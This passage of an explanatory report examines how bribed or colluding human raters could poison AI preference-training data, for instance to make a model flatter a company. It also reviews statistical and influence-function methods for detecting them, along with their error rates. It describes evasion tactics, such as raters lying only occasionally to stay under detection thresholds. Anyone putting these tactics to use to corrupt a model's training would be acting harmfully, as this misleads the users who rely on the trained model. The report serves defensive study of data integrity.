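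A buyer might therefore do better to bribe one scheduler than 17 raters. In the video test, setting some assignments in advance by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the effect.

### Raters who apply a written guideline

Many raters are supposed to apply the developer's rules rather than their own preferences. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, whose researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases and selected applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them.

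The impossibility result matters much less when a developer hires people to apply its own rules. The result measures how badly a dictatorship serves the other raters, and this developer intends its own preferences to decide the outcome. Using the median also does less harm, because raters who apply the same rule should have nearly the same weights, so there is no strongly held minority view to ignore. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, the part of the shortfall caused by differences between raters then disappears, though the method still needs many labels.

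Clear rules make bribery more expensive too, because a briber has to buy more votes to reverse a large honest majority. They also leave fewer predictable differences between raters, so there is less to gain from manipulating the assignments.

But raters who want to change the model still have a reason to lie, and many guidelines are loose enough to let them. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne considers these criteria too vague to tell raters whose standards to use. A bribed rater could call a flattering answer more helpful, and a reviewer would struggle to prove otherwise.

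Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate questions and choosing a process for each. A developer could have experts check whether an answer is true, and use a median or majority vote for questions of tone. A buyer would then find it harder to pass off a false claim about a company as a matter of taste.

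## Detecting colluding raters in rating data

Vendors record which account gave each label and when. They can search these records for signs that raters are copying one another or that an outsider is paying them. The simplest sign is that two raters agree too often.

### How much agreement is too much

Suppose Maya and Tom are each right 80% of the time, and so agree on 68% of items. If they rate the same 50 pairs of answers, they should agree about 34 times, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.68 × 0.32), or 3.3. Agreeing 48 times would be more than four standard deviations above the average. An honest pair would agree that often about once in 800,000 tries.

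This would be strong evidence against a pair the vendor already suspected. But a vendor with no suspects would test every pair, and 1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs. If every pair shared 50 items and everyone was honest, the vendor should expect these false alarms:

| Agreements that trigger an alarm | Chance for one honest pair | False alarms among 100 raters | False alarms among 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
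| 41 or more | 2.1% | 102 | about 10,300 |
| 44 or more | 0.1% | 5 | about 500 |
| 48 or more | 0.0001% | 0.006 | 0.6 |

A high threshold avoids most false alarms but misses people who copy only some of the time. If Tom copies Maya on half the items and judges the rest himself, they will agree on about 42 items.

Honest raters may also agree more than 68% of the time. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on easy items and 65% on hard ones. If half of the items are easy, their average accuracy is still 80%, but they agree on 72.5% of items. A pair that happened to share 50 easy items would have a 13% chance of agreeing on at least 48 of them, as would two experts who shared any 50 items and were right 95% of the time on both kinds.

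A shared guideline has a similar effect. If it settles 20 of the 50 items and everyone follows it, the chance that an honest pair of raters agrees on at least 48 rises from one in 800,000 to about one in 950.

Counting the errors two raters share avoids penalising good raters, because experts would share almost none. Two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time should both be wrong on about two of 50 gold questions if they work independently, and on about ten if they always give the same answer. This test needs trusted answers, and it can't distinguish raters who copy each other from strangers who ask the same chatbot.

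### What agreement tests have caught

KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, tested a similar idea on data that included raters who had admitted colluding. The data came from an e-commerce company and covered 123 people who had each rated 20 products from 1 to 10. About 30% of them had colluded, in groups of two to 11. They wanted to get paid without doing the work, and typically copied one member's ratings with small changes.

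One method first subtracts each product's average rating, so that two raters don't look alike just because they both like a popular product. It then measures how similar each pair's adjusted ratings are, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, and flags any pair above 0.85. It caught 94.74% of the colluders, and 85.71% of the raters it flagged had colluded.

These percentages are consistent with the method having caught 36 of 38 colluders and wrongly flagged six of 85 honest raters, though the paper's text mentions only 36 colluders. The false alarm rate was about 7%, unless some of those six had colluded and never confessed.

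The method would be much less reliable where collusion was rare. If ten of 1,000 raters colluded and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag nine or ten colluders and about 70 honest people. More items per rater would help. In simulations with at least 25 items, 99% or more of the flagged raters were colluders. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues recommend the method only for questions of opinion, because on questions with right answers it may flag accurate raters as colluders.

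Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, try to separate skill from collusion. Their method estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels, and from that the probability q that two raters would agree if they worked independently. If H is the probability that they collude on an item, they should agree with probability

H + (1 − H)q.

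If Maya and Tom agree on 96% of items and q is 0.68, H is about 0.88. If they agree just as often but are both experts and q is 0.905, H is about 0.58. The full method also moves H towards zero when the evidence is weak.

The results still depend heavily on what the method assumes about honest raters. In one dataset, 39 people identified which of two species of blue bird appeared in each photograph.

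| Assumption about honest raters | Pairs flagged, out of 741 |
|---|---|
| Everyone is equally accurate | 446 |
| Each person has their own accuracy | 305 |
| Each person has a separate accuracy for each species | 0 |

Nobody knows whether any of these people colluded. But allowing a separate accuracy for each species also gave the most correct answers, 88% compared with 76% and 58% under the simpler assumptions, so most of the 446 flagged pairs were probably innocent.

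In another dataset, people had decided whether photographs showed ducks. When the researchers gave the method the true proportion of duck photographs, the number of pairs it flagged rose from 301 to 878, out of 1,310. The inferred answers also became much more accurate, so the method had detected a real pattern in the ratings. But some of the flagged people may have shared the mistaken belief that a grebe is a duck, rather than colluded.

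### Raters who agree too little

Researchers also use low agreement to find raters who aren't reading what they label. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project that paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts by their position on Brexit. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.80. The researchers found that several prolific workers were labelling without reading, although the project required workers to have an approval rating of at least 98% and 1,000 accepted tasks. Many employers on the site approve bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers.

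The researchers discarded labels from workers with very low agreement and later restricted the job to people with a good record. But most posts took neither side, so a worker who always answered "neither" could probably have passed.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) shows that this weakness is common. It tested three filters on 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The dataset's makers had identified 19 of these raters as spammers. Most of the spammers' ratings looked like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas the filters work best against random answers.

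The filters did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, they increasingly excluded honest people with minority opinions and distorted the average rating. In a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, none of the filters classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

### Timing, devices and payments

The image-labelling project in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) blocked raters for at least 14 days if they answered in less than a second. It also showed raters hidden test images 10% of the time and blocked those who answered incorrectly. The test images made up about 2% of the dataset, so each one appeared about five times as often as an ordinary image, which could have helped raters recognise them. A minimum response time catches people who click without looking, but it can miss bribed raters who work at a normal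 speed.

Shared devices and payment accounts are more direct evidence that one person controls several rater accounts. But siblings may share a laptop, and a worker without a bank account may use a relative's. Account sellers can also make their accounts look separate, as Felix did with his residential proxy. There seem to be no published error rates for timing, device or payment checks in paid feedback for AI.

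Steemit's public ledger let researchers test how well money transfers identify bots. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, sorted 984 accounts by hand into 325 bots that posted automatically and 659 humans. They trained several models to tell the two apart and compared them by F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of the bots and wrongly flags few humans. The best model, which used features of the accounts' writing, posting times and followers, scored about 89 out of 100. Models that relied almost entirely on money transfers scored at most 72, and adding transfers to the other features didn't raise the best score.

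The paper's published accuracy is more consistent with its precision and recall figures if those two were swapped. In that case, the best model wrongly flagged about 23 of the 659 humans as bots. The result may also overstate how useful the writing features are, because the researchers labelled accounts as bots mainly when their posts followed a template.

Kim and colleagues looked for automatic posts, not purchased votes. Purchased votes are easier to find, by matching transfers to votes. A labelling vendor has less evidence, since preference labels contain no writing and bribes leave no public record.

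### Ratings that lean one way

A bribed rater may read every item and copy nobody. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that people trying to promote or attack a product typically rate most products close to the average and give extreme ratings to only a few targets. If Maya and Tom both rate the same 50 items, and only one mentions a buyer's company, bribing them both raises the number of items they are expected to agree on from 34 to only 34.3.

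A vendor could instead check how each rater labels comparisons about one subject. In the earlier example, a company appeared in 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, each of 100 raters saw about ten of those 1,000, and honest raters chose the flattering answer 40% of the time. The probability that an honest rater would choose it all ten times is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. If 17 raters did so, the vendor would have good reason to investigate.

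This test requires each item to be labeled by subject, and the vendor has to think of the right subject to check. Checking 100 raters on 100 subjects of this size takes 10,000 tests, so the vendor should expect about one false alarm even if all the raters have the same tastes. In practice, the vendor would probably get more, because some raters sincerely like a particular company.

Bribed raters can also lie less often to avoid detection. About 5% of honest raters would choose the flattering answer at least seven times out of ten by chance, so a bribed rater who did this would barely stand out. But if each bribed rater chose it only 70% of the time, the buyer would need to bribe about a third of the raters, instead of a sixth, to reverse the preference.

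### Why trusted answers matter

In either case, the flattering answer would win about 500 of the 1,000 comparisons instead of 400. A vendor who knows what honest raters would choose would easily notice the difference. Without that knowledge, the even split would look as if raters had simply found the two answers about equally good.

Labels alone can't show which group of raters is honest. If 60 raters always prefer the flattering answer and 40 always prefer the critical one, the company may have bribed the 60 or a rival may have bribed the 40. A method that uses only the labels usually has to assume that most raters are honest.

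Song and colleagues simulated ten raters, five of whom colluded to give the wrong answer on every item. Their method failed because it started by assuming that the majority was right. It did much better when the five colluded on only half of the items, since their other answers showed how they behaved when working alone. Song and colleagues consider collusion on every item very unlikely, and say that a few gold questions would easily expose it.

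Dong and colleagues point out that if all the raters coordinate, a system that infers accuracy from agreement will estimate everyone's accuracy at 100%. They therefore train their payment system to give particular weight to sudden changes in estimated accuracy. A sudden jump is only a warning sign, because the raters may have improved.

On matters of taste, a vendor could have people it trusts rate a random sample and compare their preferences with those of the other raters. A hundred trusted ratings would show how honest raters split, to within about ten percentage points. At $20 each, they would cost $2,000 per subject.

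### Collusion rings in peer review

At large computer science conferences, reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Authors who also act as reviewers can form a ring, ask for one another's papers and praise them. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), Jecmen, Shah and colleagues added artificial rings to two realistic sets of these requests, then tried to find the rings by looking for groups whose members had asked for unusually many of one another's papers.

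When ten colluders all asked to review one another's papers, the best method's suspects overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average. One reason is that honest reviewers can make the same pattern of requests. In data based on one conference's real requests, the researchers found 13 groups of six presumably honest reviewers who had all asked to review one another's papers, possibly because they worked on the same subject. Larger rings were easier to find. When 16 colluders all asked to review one another's papers, one method identified nearly all of them.

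A vendor could use the same approach by linking raters who agree unusually often and looking for tight groups. But people with the same training or cultural background might form such groups too.

In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) simulated reviewers who collude with strangers they find on social media, with colluders making up 5% of all reviewers. They set four detectors to wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers, and none had an F1 score above 32 out of 100. Among 1,000 reviewers, that score would mean catching about 19 of the 50 colluders and flagging about 48 honest people. A detector that caught all 50 colluders would still score only 68 because of the 48 false alarms.

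Overall statistics didn't reveal the collusion either. Under the most sophisticated strategy, colluders pushed out 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers barely changed because the replacements were nearly as good. For the same reason, a vendor's overall quality checks could miss dishonest labels on close calls.

Random assignment worked better than detection. Capping the chance that any reviewer would get a particular paper reduced how often colluders using this strategy got the papers they wanted from 67% to 31%. The assignments kept about 97% of the original match between reviewers' expertise and papers. Randomness also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other, because it is harder to tell whether a partner who didn't get the promised paper was unlucky or never asked for it.

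### Random assignment, overlap and limits

Vendors usually choose which items raters get, so colluding raters start with less control over their assignments than colluding peer reviewers do. Random assignment is easy if any rater can do any item, but harder on a specialist project, where only a few people may be qualified.

Spreading raters widely also weakens agreement tests. Suppose each of 1,000 raters labels 1,000 items, and the vendor assigns three raters at random to each item. Any two raters will share only about two items, far too few to test.

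The vendor could instead divide the raters at random into groups of ten. It would give a tenth of the items to three raters from the same group, and the rest to one rater each. This would cost 20% more than collecting one label per item, and each pair in a group would share about 56 items. The vendor would test only 4,500 pairs instead of 499,500, so it would get fewer false alarms. If one manager controlled 40 of the accounts, about seven pairs of those accounts would share a group. Those pairs would stand out if the manager's workers copied from each other, but not if they rated honestly except on items that involved one company.

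*Un-Doubling Diffusion* limited each person to 200 tasks a day to get labels from a wider mix of people. Such a limit also makes each bribed account less useful to a buyer. If no account can supply more than 1% of the labels, a buyer needs at least 17 accounts to control a sixth of them. But a manager may already control 40, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the vendor's identity checks. The limit also reduces the earnings of honest people who want to work more and leaves the vendor fewer labels per account to test.

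### Re-rating the labels that matter most

A vendor can't afford to have experts check every label, but it can choose the ones that seem to do the most damage. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a reward model would change if one label counted slightly more in its training. They start with a small set of trusted comparisons and calculate each label's influence as

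−gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

g measures how the model's error on the trusted comparisons changes as its parameters change, gᵢ measures the same for the penalty on label i, and H measures the curvature of the total training penalty. If the result is positive, giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

In one test, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. The method ranked a random flipped label as more harmful than a random unflipped one 80% of the time. It did so 71% of the time when the flipped labels favoured flattering answers. The other statistical methods they tried scored about 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

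They then applied the method to the original labels and asked people to check the 100 it ranked as most harmful.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ranked most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

At $20 per check, finding each wrong label would cost about $43 with this method, compared with $154 with random checking. The computation is also manageable, at about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model. But 38 of the 100 labels were correct, and an honest rater could have made any of the 47 mistakes, so the method is better suited to correcting data than to punishing raters.

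It also works best when the vendor knows which bias to look for. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but the researchers had selected them to reveal a particular bias. When the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset, the success rate fell from 80% to 62%. A vendor that wanted to catch raters favouring one company would probably need trusted comparisons about that company.

### The cost of a false accusation

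Nobody seems to have measured how often vendors ban honest raters, but KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' error rates give some idea of how many could be banned. In the example with 1,000 raters and ten colluders, a vendor that banned everyone the method flagged would ban about 70 honest people. If each lost 20 days of work at $133 a day, they would lose about $186,000 in total.

An accused rater may also find it hard to appeal. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers from telling workers why they are suspected. This stops cheats from learning how to avoid the checks, but it also means that honest workers don't know what to rebut. Some of them may then turn to rented accounts.

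Jecmen and colleagues warn that false accusations could damage reviewers' reputations or lead conferences to reject their papers. They suggest that when the evidence is weaker, conferences could avoid assigning suspected colluders to review each other's papers. A vendor could stop giving suspected pairs of raters the same items, which would do almost no harm to honest raters.

Another mild response is to count a suspected group as one rater. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues did this, the typical error that collusion caused in a product's average rating fell from about 5% to 0.7%. Honest people in a wrongly flagged group would lose some influence but keep their jobs.

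A vendor could require a second kind of evidence before closing an account. If another test wrongly flagged 5% of honest raters, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, requiring both would reduce the 70 wrongful bans to three or four. In practice, the mistakes may be related. For example, two honest sisters might be flagged both for sharing a laptop and for giving similar ratings.
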